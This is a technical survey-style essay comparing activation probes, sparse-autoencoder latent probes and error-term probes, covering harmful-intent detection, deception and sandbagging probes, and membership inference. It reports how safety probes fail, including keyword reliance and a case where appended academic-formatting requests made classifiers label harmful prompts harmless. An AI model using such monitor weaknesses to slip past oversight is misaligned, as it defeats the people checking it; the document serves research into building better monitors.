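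Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of prompts with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of harmful instructions. They also misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

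Two abstracts from 2026 report similar problems. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of intent probes falls from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words are removed. This is far worse than guessing. The probes rank nearly every pair of positive and negative examples in the wrong order, which suggests that they rely on a misleading cue, not that the signal is missing. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports drops of 8 to 38 points for probes that detect sycophancy, bias and deliberate underperformance when text that reveals the behaviour is removed.

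The criticism also applies to Gemma 2 9B IT, the model that Smith and colleagues used. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes that monitor conversations about chemical and biological weapons in this and other models. Existing probes often raised false alarms when experts used sensitive terms for harmless purposes, even when the training data contained many harmless conversations on the subject. They changed the training objective so that several stretches of text had to support an alarm, not just a few high-scoring tokens. This reduced the false alarms, though the gains for Gemma 2 were modest. Some of the dependence on keywords therefore seems to come from how researchers train probes, not necessarily from a lack of better information in the activations.

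Other results narrow this criticism. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off, which can fall sharply on new data even if the ranking remains good. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on AdvBench and Alpaca and tested them on harmful prompts from two other datasets. Averaged over 12 small models, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98, even against harmless prompts with alarming words. But training data can easily contain shortcuts. In the same study, AdvBench prompts end with a full stop and Alpaca prompts typically don't, so final punctuation alone gave an AUROC above 0.99 until Llorente-Saguer removed it.

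Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes on four Llama and Qwen models with classifiers that use only the text of the prompt. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts contain the same alarming words, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 and the best text classifier had 0.73, so the probes use more than the words. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's fell to 0.64. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

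*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper with some of the same authors, shows how much a good baseline depends on the prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A plain linear probe that averages over tokens missed 14% of short attacks, 70% of attacks inside jailbreaks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, which takes the highest weighted average over short stretches of text, missed 9%, 2% and 3%. The score of 0.999 on Gemma 2 therefore doesn't show how well plain linear probes detect other harmful requests.

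### What the keyword problem does to the comparison

The activation probe and the reconstruction probe used the same prompts and labels. Even if both partly rely on keywords, the gap between them shows that reconstruction loses information useful for predicting the labels of new prompts. In that case, though, it is less certain that the lost information is about harmful intent.

Dangerous words alone don't distinguish the harmful prompts, because the harmless word-counting prompts contain the same words, but other cues might. Smith and colleagues describe adding jailbreaks only to harmful prompts, so jailbreak-like phrasing would predict the label even in the OOD set, where the particular jailbreaks are new. AdvBench supplies harmful prompts and other datasets supply harmless ones, so differences in style between the sources could also help predict the label. If the SAE dropped one of these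 cues, the table would show a loss that had little to do with intent.

The tiny in-distribution losses are also less reassuring if word counts are nearly enough to separate datasets like HarmBench and Alpaca. A reconstruction could then lose most of what the model represents about intent and still contain enough information to tell such datasets apart.

Prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, as in XSTest, would make a better comparison. One could train an activation probe, a reconstruction probe and a text-only classifier on the same examples, then test all three on such prompts. If the reconstruction probe's score fell towards the text classifier's while the activation probe's stayed well above it, the SAE would be preserving the words but losing information about intent. If the two probes scored about the same, the loss of 0.048 would more likely come from cues specific to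 the original datasets.

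## Latents against plain linear probes on many tasks

Harmful intent is only one label, and latent probes might do better on others. They lack the information in the error term, which the SAE discards, but they choose among a few latents that often have a recognisable meaning. This could help when the training data are too scarce or too flawed for an activation probe to find the right direction. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for this benefit by comparing latent probes with activation probes on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets.

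### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

The datasets range from easy tasks, such as detecting the phrase "living room" or telling which sport an athlete plays, to hard ones, such as predicting whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The prompts have 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the main probes use only the last token. Most experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. A smaller set on Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

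The researchers trained five kinds of classifier on activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They trained only logistic regression on latents. To simulate someone who can try every method but can't look at the test data, they picked the activation classifier with the highest validation AUROC for each dataset and recorded its test AUROC. They then repeated the selection with latent probes among the candidates, and measured the SAE's contribution as the change in test AUROC.

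With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, a latent probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding latent probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. An extra candidate can lower the test score because it may score best on the validation data by luck.

The researchers then made training harder by cutting the number of examples to as few as 2, varying the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%, and flipping up to half of the training labels. Adding latent probes did not improve average performance at any level of scarcity or imbalance. Flipped labels corrupt the validation data too, so for that condition they directly compared one latent probe with logistic regression on activations. The latent probe did worse on average. It also often did worse on the eight datasets with out-of-distribution test prompts.

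The size of the deficit depends on the task. On questions about everyday physics, logistic regression on the last token's activation had an AUROC of 0.885, and the best of six SAE variants had 0.854. On moral judgements the scores were 0.833 and 0.794. Both methods had perfect scores on the "living room" task, and on headlines from the Trump presidency the best SAE variant scored 1.000, compared with 0.987 for logistic regression.

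Some details of the design put the latent probes at a disadvantage. Adding several at once gives them more chances to score best on validation data by luck, though the best latent probe also did worse than the best baseline in a direct comparison. All the main experiments used the layer where activation probes did best, and a concept that needs many latents there might need only a few at another layer. However, the researchers chose the SAEs' sparsity using test scores, which slightly favours the latent probes.

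### Lower reconstruction error, hardly better probes

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs generally reconstruct activations better at a given L0. Probes trained on their latents had slightly higher AUROCs, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread of the data. The improvement in reconstruction may come mostly from features unrelated to the labels.

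Better reconstruction sometimes goes with better probing. Raising L0 and enlarging the dictionary both reduce reconstruction error, but among the Gemma Scope SAEs only a higher L0 gave clearly better latent probes. Dictionary size hardly mattered, and larger dictionaries were if anything slightly worse. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports a similar result for spam detection with few positive examples. An SAE with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259 did worse than one with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 408, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of dictionary size from that of L0.

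Perhaps a higher L0 helps because a weak latent relevant to the label is more likely to stay active on the probed token. A larger dictionary with the same L0 contains more directions, but still only a few can be active on each token. A high L0 also means that more latents describe each activation, but this makes the description harder for a person to read.

### Pooling latents over the whole prompt

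Latent probes look better in studies where they use every token. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic datasets and one written by people. They max-pooled each latent, taking its highest activation anywhere in the prompt.

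With max-pooling, the latent classifiers matched or slightly beat the activation classifiers on the synthetic datasets. On the human-written prompts, classifiers that used only the last token did better, and the activation classifiers slightly outperformed the latent ones for Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of the SAEs were trained on extra biology text, which improved results on everything except the human-written prompts.

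The latents outperformed the activations most clearly under distribution shift. On synthetic prompts translated into other languages or into encodings such as base64, the latent classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the activation classifier 0.90. In the harmful-intent experiment on Gemma, by contrast, latent probes generalised worse. Bricken's SAE was trained on data that was 90% biology, so it may have learned the relevant concepts more thoroughly.

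The latents also made it easy for Bricken and colleagues to find a weakness that the latent classifier and the activation classifier shared. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" activated on requests for academic formatting, such as an abstract of a certain length. When they appended such requests to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers labelled almost all of them harmless.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, ran a similar comparison on a version of GPT-4o. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained without task-specific data. Probes on max-pooled latents detected harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions better than an activation probe on the last token. They did worse on the sentiment of film reviews when training data were scarce, probably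 because the last token holds most of the sentiment information and pooling adds noise. In two of four tests of generalisation, from English to other languages and between single texts and conversations, the latent probes did worse out of distribution than activation probes with the same in-distribution score.

They also tested a simpler way to gather information from the whole text. They appended a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained an activation probe on the last token after it. This probe did about as well as pooled latents with plentiful data and better with scarce data, but it requires running the model again on the text and the question.

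In both studies, the latents' advantage could come from the dictionary or from using more tokens. Max-pooling the activations is a poor control for this because a concept's direction usually involves many coordinates, and taking each coordinate's maximum separately can combine values from unrelated tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling made activation probes worse.

An attention probe is a fairer baseline. It learns two vectors, q and v, and scores a prompt with activations x₁, x₂, … as

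score = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + …

The weights a₁, a₂, … are positive and sum to 1, and each is proportional to exp(q·x) for its token. So q determines how much each token counts, and the probe uses v to predict the label from the weighted tokens.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent probes on the last token beat the activation baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooling, latent probes beat the same last-token baselines on 19.6%. When attention probes were added to the activation baselines, the latents' share fell to 8.7%. These percentages represent small counts. They would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins on 46 datasets, although the paper describes a sample of 60.

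Neither the Anthropic study nor the OpenAI study included an attention probe, so neither shows that latents beat the best use of the activations. Besides pooling, the favourable and unfavourable studies differ in which latents they select, which classifier they train and which baseline they choose, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out. It proposes varying one of these choices at a time in a matched study that fixes the model, layer, data split and tuning effort.

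### Detecting a concept with a single latent

*AxBench* (2025) runs a stricter test, in which a single latent has to detect a concept. The benchmark takes its concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it. These latents had an average AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.940 for linear probes. An even simpler method, which uses the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the concept, had 0.942.

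Most of this gap comes from the descriptions. Using labelled examples to pick the best latent instead raised the average to 0.917, only 0.023 below the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues report one latent that detects whether a place is in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description is about the names of researchers and scientific authors. If a description is wrong, someone searching for dangerous behaviour without labelled examples can miss a latent that would have worked.

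*Steering LLMs?* (2026) responds to the benchmark's steering half, which uses latents to change what a model writes. With a better method of labelling latents, SAEs performed about as well as LoRA, a common form of lightweight fine-tuning. This supports the view that bad labels held the latents back, but it does not change the detection scores.

### Deception

Few comparisons involve deception, the case that matters most for an audit. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on activations and on SAE latents of Gemma 2 27B and found that the two performed similarly. This similarity is reassuring only if the activation probes work well. In the same paper, logistic regression on the activations of a Mistral model had an average AUROC of 0.47 across four kinds of lies, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie averaged 0.93,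 using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. The model's activations therefore contained a usable signal, but the ordinary probes had learned the wrong rule from their training data. If the Gemma probes had the same problem, comparing them could not establish whether the SAE had lost the deception signal.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show how to tell whether a probe fails because it learned a bad rule or because its input lacks the necessary information. They used datasets that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had assembled to test deception probes. They reduced Llama 3.1 8B's activations to the 100 principal components that varied most in a role-playing dataset, rather than to SAE latents. A probe trained on role-playing, using the full activations, had an AUROC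 of just 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. A probe trained on sandbagging examples, and limited to the 100 components, reached 0.869. The 100 components therefore contained information about sandbagging, but training on role-playing examples didn't produce a probe that used it well.

The same study offers some support for the hope behind sparse probing. Yoo and Skapars used labelled target examples to choose 8 to 15 components. Probes restricted to these and trained only on role-playing transferred almost as well as probes trained on the target data. Restricting a probe to the right few inputs can evidently improve generalisation a great deal. When a language model chose the components from descriptions, without target data, the score rose only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, but from 0.706 to 0.881 on a dataset about concealed insider trading.

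### A different dictionary that narrowly wins

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that the poor results come from how SAEs learn their dictionaries, not from the idea of a sparse dictionary. An SAE's encoder calculates the strengths of all the latents in one step. Their alternative, DL-FISTA, solves a small optimisation problem for each activation to find a sparse set of strengths, and learns its dictionary from those solutions.

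One experiment used artificial data with known concepts. Classifiers were trained on some combinations of concepts and tested on new ones. A linear probe can fail here because several concepts share the same few dimensions, so a rule that fits the familiar combinations may misclassify the new ones. With the true dictionary, the optimisation method was about 97% accurate. With a learned dictionary and up to 500 concepts, it reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With thousands of concepts, it could no longer learn a good dictionary and did worse than the linear probe.

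The researchers also kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced the encoder with the optimisation method. This barely helped, which implies that the dictionary's directions were wrong. Engels and colleagues had found a similar result on Gemma, where a better encoder left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the learned dictionary averaged 95.79% accuracy over eight text classification datasets, compared with 95.62% for the activation probe and 94.63% for a TopK SAE. The learned dictionary beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the activation probe on six. This changes the ranking, but the lead over the activation probe is only 0.17 percentage points, and the tests on real data were all in distribution. The larger advantage on new combinations of concepts has been shown only on artificial data.

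*Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the 113 datasets to compare another dictionary method with six SAEs, using only the best one or five latents from each. This test can show which dictionary best concentrates a concept in a few latents, but not whether any of them beats a probe that reads the whole activation.

### Three causes of a deficit

A latent probe can fall short of an activation probe because the SAE left information in the error term, because information about the label is spread over more latents than the probe is allowed to use, or because the probe overfits. If the information is in the error term, even a thorough audit of the latents may not recover it. If it is spread over many latents, a probe that uses more of them can find it, but an auditor who inspects latents one at a time may not. Overfitting is a problem with the probe and its training data.

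| Cause | Comparison that isolates it | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Information left in the error term | Activation probe against reconstruction probe | Smith and colleagues, for harmful intent |
| Label spread over many latents | The same latent probe with few, many and all latents | Kantamneni and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing, from few to many; Barin-Pacela and colleagues used all |
| Overfitting | Dense latent probe against reconstruction probe, or the same latent probe with more examples | Kantamneni and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing varied the number of examples |

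There is fairly direct evidence that task information is spread across many latents. On almost all of the 113 datasets, AUROC rose as Kantamneni and colleagues increased the number of latents from 1 to 512, usually without a sudden jump. The amount of spreading varies by concept, since Tillman and Mossing needed only 10 latents to detect harassment competitively when they had enough training data. Spreading can't fully explain why probes on latents do worse, though, because the probes in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* could use every latent of the TopK SAE and were still a percentage point less accurate than the activation probe.

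That remaining point could come from the error term or from overfitting, since a probe with 16,384 inputs has many weights to fit. But the DL-FISTA probe had just as many inputs and did slightly better than the activation probe. The number of weights alone therefore doesn't explain the SAE's deficit, which makes lost information more likely. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions would have tested this directly.

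Tillman and Mossing trained probes on the values W_enc x + b_enc, which the encoder computes before the sparsity step sets nearly all of them to zero. On film reviews, a last-token probe on these values was competitive with the activation probe. This suggests that the encoder's directions can express the label and that the sparsity step removes some of that information. With max-pooling, the sparsity step made no noticeable difference, perhaps because a latent that is zero on one token can be active on another.

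Bricken and colleagues came closest to testing the error term itself. They trained a classifier on error terms and added its predicted probabilities to the latent classifier's inputs. For Claude 3 Sonnet, with probes on the last token, this closed the gap between latents and activations. The result does not prove that the error term held what the latents lacked, because the error term alone did about as well as the latents or the activations.

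They suggest that shrinkage from the SAE's sparsity penalty left a remnant of every feature in the error term, which would then repeat information in the latents. The extra input might then have helped only because it came from a classifier that had overfitted less. They did not investigate further, and their comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

Using few latents may also protect against overfitting. One of the 113 datasets labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a vote among three language models disagreed with about a quarter of its labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and the activation probe agreed with it much less often than either. This is probably because a probe with thousands of weights can learn the mistakes in its training labels. The three classifiers were about equally accurate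 over all sentences, so the single latent must have done worse on the sentences with undisputed labels.

The causes of latent probes' poor performance are harder to separate out of distribution (OOD). To investigate them, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, then removed the less relevant ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the OOD AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, far less than the probes had lost under the shift. On the "living room" task, the top latent had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French ones. It did not activate on the French translation, so even a probe that relied on the most relevant latent would have failed.

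That failure doesn't show that the SAE lost the concept in French. Another latent may respond to the French phrase, in which case the information is spread across languages and an English training set can't reveal it. The phrase may also be represented mainly in the error term. A dense latent probe and a reconstruction probe retrained on French prompts would help distinguish these possibilities.

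## Probing the error term directly for truth, speaker and logical combinations

Training probes on an SAE's error term is the most direct way to find out what information the term contains. Tim Hua did this in a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* (Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the probes alongside a separate study of how the error term affects a grammar task. In the first experiments, probes did better on the error term than on the full activation, even for simple properties. The advantage disappeared when Hua trained the probes differently.

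### Alice, Bob and XOR

Hua used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope SAEs. Each text was a speaker's name followed by a short statement about a city, such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia". The speaker was Alice or Bob, the statement did or did not contain "not", and the claim was true or false. Hua trained linear probes for these three properties and for the XOR of each pair, always at the last token.

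XOR, short for "exclusive or", holds when exactly one of two properties does. "Alice XOR true" holds for Alice's false statements and Bob's true ones. Suppose a model stores two properties a and b as two coordinates, each 0 or 1. The four kinds of statement then form the corners of a square, and the two kinds for which the XOR holds are at opposite corners. A linear rule with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c would have to satisfy

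w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0

c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0

Adding the first line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0, so no such rule exists. If the four kinds are equally common, a linear rule can still be right 75% of the time, for instance by detecting whether at least one property holds. An XOR probe is therefore interesting only if its accuracy is well above 75%.

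To do better, a probe needs something extra in the activation, such as a direction for the AND of the two properties, which holds when both do:

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

Language models seem to have such extra directions. Hua's data follow a design from *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024). Marks set out to disprove Rohin Shah's claim that models represent XORs linearly even without an obvious use for them, but his probes on LLaMA-2-13B had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on every XOR he tried, including "Alice XOR not". The XOR directions were weaker than those of the basic properties. Negation appeared in the first principal component of the activations and the speaker in the third, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

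In theory, a model might have these directions without needing them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently wide one-layer network with random weights very probably represents the AND of every pair of its input features, as long as few features are active at once. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute ANDs and found that a different linear combination of the same neurons gives any other logical function of two inputs, including XOR. But chance probably doesn't fully explain the directions in LLaMA. Marks repeated the probing on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and concluded that random computation did not explain the results.

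### The hypothesis and its first test

Hua hypothesized that models hold features for more or less basic facts about the input and features for logical combinations of these facts. Hua expected the combinations to be weak and rarely active, so an SAE would gain little from learning them and they would end up in the error term.

Experiments on artificial data support the idea that SAEs neglect rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features when some were more frequent than others, and three other designs recovered only 7% to 9%. The recovered features were mostly the most frequent ones.

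The rarity assumption fits ANDs better than XORs. If two independent properties each hold on 1% of tokens, their AND holds on 0.01%, but their XOR holds on almost 2%. An SAE would therefore be likely to miss the AND, and by the formula above, losing the AND is enough to make the XOR impossible to decode linearly.

One of the three XORs in the data, "true XOR not", is also a natural concept. Because "not" reverses a statement's truth value, this XOR holds exactly when the city is in the named country. The example about Krasnodar is false and contains "not", and the city is in Russia. A model needs this fact to judge the statement, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect it in the error term, and the two XORs that involve the speaker are better tests.

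The first results seemed to support the hypothesis, since probes decoded the XORs more accurately from the error term than from the reconstruction. But accuracy on the reconstruction was also very high. Hua guessed that the reconstruction might have enough room to include the XOR directions by accident. Marks suggested to Hua that probes did better on the error term because arbitrary XORs don't correspond to anything meaningful, so SAEs don't learn them. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require a special class of logical features that models store in weak directions.

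Neither explanation fits the results for the basic properties. Error probes also beat reconstruction probes and activation probes at detecting the speaker, negation and truth. An SAE's failure to learn logical combinations can't explain why error probes would be the best at detecting whether Alice is speaking.

Hua considered whether subtracting the SAE's reconstruction removes noise. Most latents are unrelated to any given label, so the error term might carry a cleaner signal. This is possible in principle. The error term can't hold more information than the activation, but because the SAE is nonlinear, a linear probe could find some information more easily after the subtraction.

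### A different way of training reverses the ranking

Hua next tried the datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled. The error term again gave slightly but consistently more accurate probes.

All of these probes were trained with AdamW, a standard neural-network optimiser that adjusts weights in many small steps, and Hua had left its main settings at their defaults. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights also gives a linear probe, but it is usually fitted with a solver that finds the best weights for the chosen penalty. Switching to it raised accuracy in every case, and the best probes were now those trained on the activation rather than the error term.

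Hua concluded that poorly chosen AdamW settings had probably caused the earlier advantage, and would now be sceptical of any result from probes trained this way. The XOR comparison also used AdamW, so its result is weak evidence for either the hypothesis or Marks's simpler explanation, because the difference they were meant to explain may come from the optimiser.

### How a smaller norm can favour the error term

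In these experiments, the error term had about half the norm of the activation or the reconstruction. Hua noticed that AdamW probes were sensitive to norms but did not investigate why. A likely reason is that AdamW is based on Adam, which divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size, whereas ordinary gradient descent takes larger steps when the gradient is larger. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) describes how this division makes early steps depend mostly on the gradient's sign, so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate.

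At a learning rate of 0.001, a step in one weight changes the probe's score by 0.004 if the input coordinate is 4, but by only 0.002 if it is 2. Halving every input therefore has nearly the same effect as halving the learning rate. If the default rate was too high for activations, it would have suited error probes better merely because their inputs were smaller. This would also explain why probes on reconstructions did badly, since reconstructions have almost the same norm as activations.

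The learning rate can matter even after a probe classifies every training example correctly. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so a probe with fewer training examples than this can almost always fit them perfectly, and many different weight vectors will do it. Fan and Szepesvári show that Adam first approaches the classifier with the widest margin between classes for a fixed size of the largest weight. Much later, it approaches the one with the widest margin for a fixed length of the whole weight vector. This change can improve or worsen accuracy on new data. Two probes trained for the same number of steps may be at different stages, so their test scores can differ even if their inputs are equally informative. The analysis covers Adam without AdamW's weight decay and with a shrinking learning rate, so it suggests but doesn't establish what happened in Hua's experiments.

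Logistic regression is also sensitive to scale. If the inputs are halved, the weights must double to give the same scores, which quadruples a penalty on squared weights. This can hide a weak signal in the error term, but it can also prevent overfitting and make the error probe look better.

The norm may not be the only cause. An SAE removes much of the activation's variance in its strongest directions, and probes may be easier to optimise on an error term with more even variance. If doubling the error terms and retraining the AdamW probes removed the advantage, the norm would be the likely cause.

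### Steering with a truth probe, and removing irrelevant latents

Hua also tested whether the directions found by the AdamW truth probes affect what the model writes. The prompt contained two labelled statements, one about Oakland and one about Canberra, then a new statement followed by "This statement is:". Hua trained new truth probes at the final colon and used them to push the model towards or away from answering "True". The error probe's direction had a weaker effect, as Hua had expected.

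This doesn't show that the model ignores information about truth in the error term, because a good direction for classifying can be a poor one for steering. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses one direction to trace how a model computes a concept and another to measure how accurately a probe classifies it:

tracing: μ⁺ − μ⁻

classification: Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the two classes, and Σ is the covariance within the classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions with little variation, which helps a classifier even if those directions have little effect on the output. According to the paper, the plain difference μ⁺ − μ⁻ is more closely tied to what models write than the direction of a logistic regression probe is.

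The plain difference between the two classes' average activations would also allow a fairer comparison. Since x = x̂ + e, this difference is exactly the sum of the differences in the average reconstruction and the average error term. Steering with each part separately would show how much of the effect comes from the error term.

In a last experiment, Hua returned to the idea that SAEs could remove noise. For each concept, Hua used the SAE to remove active but irrelevant latents from the activation before training a probe. This should have helped if irrelevant latents were a serious problem for activation probes, but the new probes did not really outperform ordinary ones. A linear probe can already ignore an irrelevant direction by giving it no weight. Removing the direction first helps only if the probe has too few examples to learn this, and Hua suspects any remaining gain is too small to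 matter.

### Controls for a sound error probe

Matching the scale of the probes' inputs removes the most obvious source of unfairness in comparing them. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) measured how much noise probes at different layers could tolerate and found that most of the difference between layers reflected the size of the activations. It corrected for this by rescaling each layer's activations to the same root mean square and retraining the probes. The same correction would suit activations, reconstructions and error terms, but it leaves differences in the shape of their variance, which standardising each coordinate can reduce. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calculates the scaling factors from the training data alone, then applies them to the test data.

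Each input also needs its own penalty strength, chosen on validation data. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, provides a suitable protocol. It tries seven penalties from 10⁻⁴ to 10² in its solver's units, picks the one with the best validation AUROC, and checks that the solver has converged, as it did in all 840 fits. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead chooses the penalty by cross-validation and repeats the standardisation within each training fold to prevent leakage from the held-out data.

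Shuffled labels test for other kinds of leakage. A probe trained on random labels should score about 0.5 on independent test data, whichever vector it takes as input. This control would probably not have caught Hua's artefact, because a badly chosen learning rate leaves all the shuffled-label probes at chance. It can also mislead if the training and test data are not independent, as commenters noticed when some of Marks's probes scored well below 0.5. Suppose a dataset has ten true and ten false statements about India, and the training set contains nine of the true ones and seven of the false ones. One true and three false statements remain for testing, so a probe that has learned to call statements about India true will be right on one in four. Keeping all statements about a city or country on the same side of the split prevents this.

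Even a well-trained error probe can't show whether the error term adds anything to the reconstruction. A joint probe can, because it takes both vectors and gives each its own weights:

score = u·x̂ + v·e + c

The joint probe reduces to a reconstruction probe when v = 0 and to an activation probe when u = v. Its improvement over the reconstruction probe measures what the error term contributes. Since the joint probe has twice as many weights, it needs to be compared with a probe of the same size whose error terms come from other examples chosen at random. The two vectors also need to be on the same scale. In *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026), which combines several kinds of measurements of neural network weights, standardising each kind first raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 68.8%.

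If a joint probe beats even the activation probe, the SAE may have computed part of what the joint probe decodes. An SAE latent that activates only when two properties occur together computes their AND, which may not have been linearly readable in the activation. An XOR decoded from the reconstruction or the error term is therefore evidence about the model only if an activation probe can decode it too.

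The joint probe can also find information that neither vector provides alone. Suppose the reconstruction keeps the directions for "Alice" and "true" but leaves the direction for their AND in the error term. If the four combinations of speaker and truth value are equally common, a probe for "Alice XOR true" can reach at most 75% accuracy on either vector alone, while a joint probe can reach 100%.

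## Two tests in which the error term carried more signal than the reconstruction

Hua's error probes lost their lead after a change of training method. Two other studies from 2026 also found more signal in the error term than in the reconstruction. One trained separate detectors on reconstructions and error terms to tell whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data, so the detectors' scores show what information each part holds. The other, on code that cheats on its tests, split the score of an existing probe between the two parts, which shows only where that probe gets its signal.

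### Detecting a document in the fine-tuning data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular document was in a model's training data. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on letters from its patients, anyone who can show that a letter was in the data learns that its writer was a patient. According to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), attacks on language models typically rely on the model's loss on the document, on likelihood ratios or on calibration. The idea is that a model predicts text from its training data better than similar text it has never seen.

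*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tests whether an SAE preserves this kind of evidence. In controlled replications on Pythia, a family of open research models, detection was weaker on the reconstruction, but detectors trained on the error term recovered much of the lost signal. The error term also carried more signal than the reconstruction across ten combinations of model and SAE, from six architecture families. The abstract does not report the size of these differences.

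Several controls tested whether the detectors had learned something other than membership. If the fine-tuning documents are longer than the comparison documents, or use different words, a classifier can separate them without information from the model. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* warns that high scores in this field often have such causes, for example when the two sets come from different periods. In the workshop paper, document length, word counts and vector norms did not explain the pattern, and a test with shuffled labels made chance an unlikely explanation.

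These controls are less useful for explaining why the error term beats the reconstruction. Hua's artefact could have passed all of them. They check whether a vector's norm predicts membership, but they don't give both detectors inputs of the same scale, and testing ten settings adds little protection if all ten use the same training recipe. The loss of detection when moving from activations to reconstructions is stronger evidence, because the two have nearly the same norm.

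Another useful control is to run the same detector on the model before fine-tuning, when it can't yet have memorised anything. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) does this for a model trained on mathematics problems. Logistic regression on the model's activations had AUROCs between 0.29 and 0.55 before fine-tuning, depending on the layer, and between 0.30 and 0.55 afterwards. The probe therefore found no clear sign of membership, although an attack based on the model's loss reached 0.61. The experiment first reduced the activations to 30 principal components. If evidence of membership lies in directions with little variance, this step could have removed it, much as an SAE might.

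AUROC may also be the wrong measure for privacy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, emphasises the share of training documents an attack identifies at a fixed false-alarm rate, because an attack that does poorly on average can still identify a few documents with confidence. An SAE might prevent an attacker from identifying these few documents while barely changing the AUROC, or lower the AUROC a good deal without protecting them.

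The result may occur because fine-tuning moves activations in directions that were absent from the SAE's training data, which came from the original model. But the latents of such an SAE do respond to fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that they differed considerably before and after fine-tuning, even though the activations had very high cosine similarity. A change that affects all texts alike can reveal that someone has fine-tuned the model, but not which documents they used. Identifying a document requires evidence that distinguishes it from similar documents outside the training set, and this evidence may be much weaker than the evidence of fine-tuning itself.

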